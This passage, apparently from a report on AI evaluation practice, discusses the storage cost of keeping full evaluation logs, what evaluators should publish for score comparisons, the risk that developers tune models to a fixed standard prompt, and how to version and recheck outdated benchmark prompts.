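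Storage is a weaker objection for question-and-answer tests. DeepSeek's setup for GPQA-Diamond produces 12,672 answers (64 for each of 198 questions). If every answer reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, at about four characters per token, the plain text would take up less than 2 gigabytes before compression. Multi-step tasks can take more space because each turn may repeat the whole history. A game with 1,000 turns and 175,000 characters of context at each turn would need 175 megabytes. Saving only the new text from each turn, along with the rule for dropping old messages, would avoid most of that.

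The larger burden is the time people spend documenting runs and checking logs for private or dangerous material. The Network does not settle which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. For comparisons with a published score, a sensible minimum is to publish the complete prompt, the extraction code and the mark for each question, since these take up little space and are hard to reconstruct later.

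A drawback of fixed standard prompts is that once developers know the exact wording and layout, they can train their models to do well with it. Scores would rise under that prompt but might not under others. ISED similarly warns that "overly rigid approaches risk encouraging gaming or limiting innovation". An evaluator can check for this by running a sample of the questions with new wording and comparing how much each model's score falls.

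A standard prompt can also become outdated without anyone gaming it. Eight worked examples with reasoning were a sensible default for GSM8K in 2022, but worked examples can lower the scores of newer models such as Mathstral. Maintainers who replace an outdated prompt should give the new one its own version number and run several models under both. Comparing the results shows whether the change shifted all the models' scores by about the same amount. If it didn't, researchers shouldn't use a fixed correction to convert old scores, and they need to rerun any baseline that matters to a claim.
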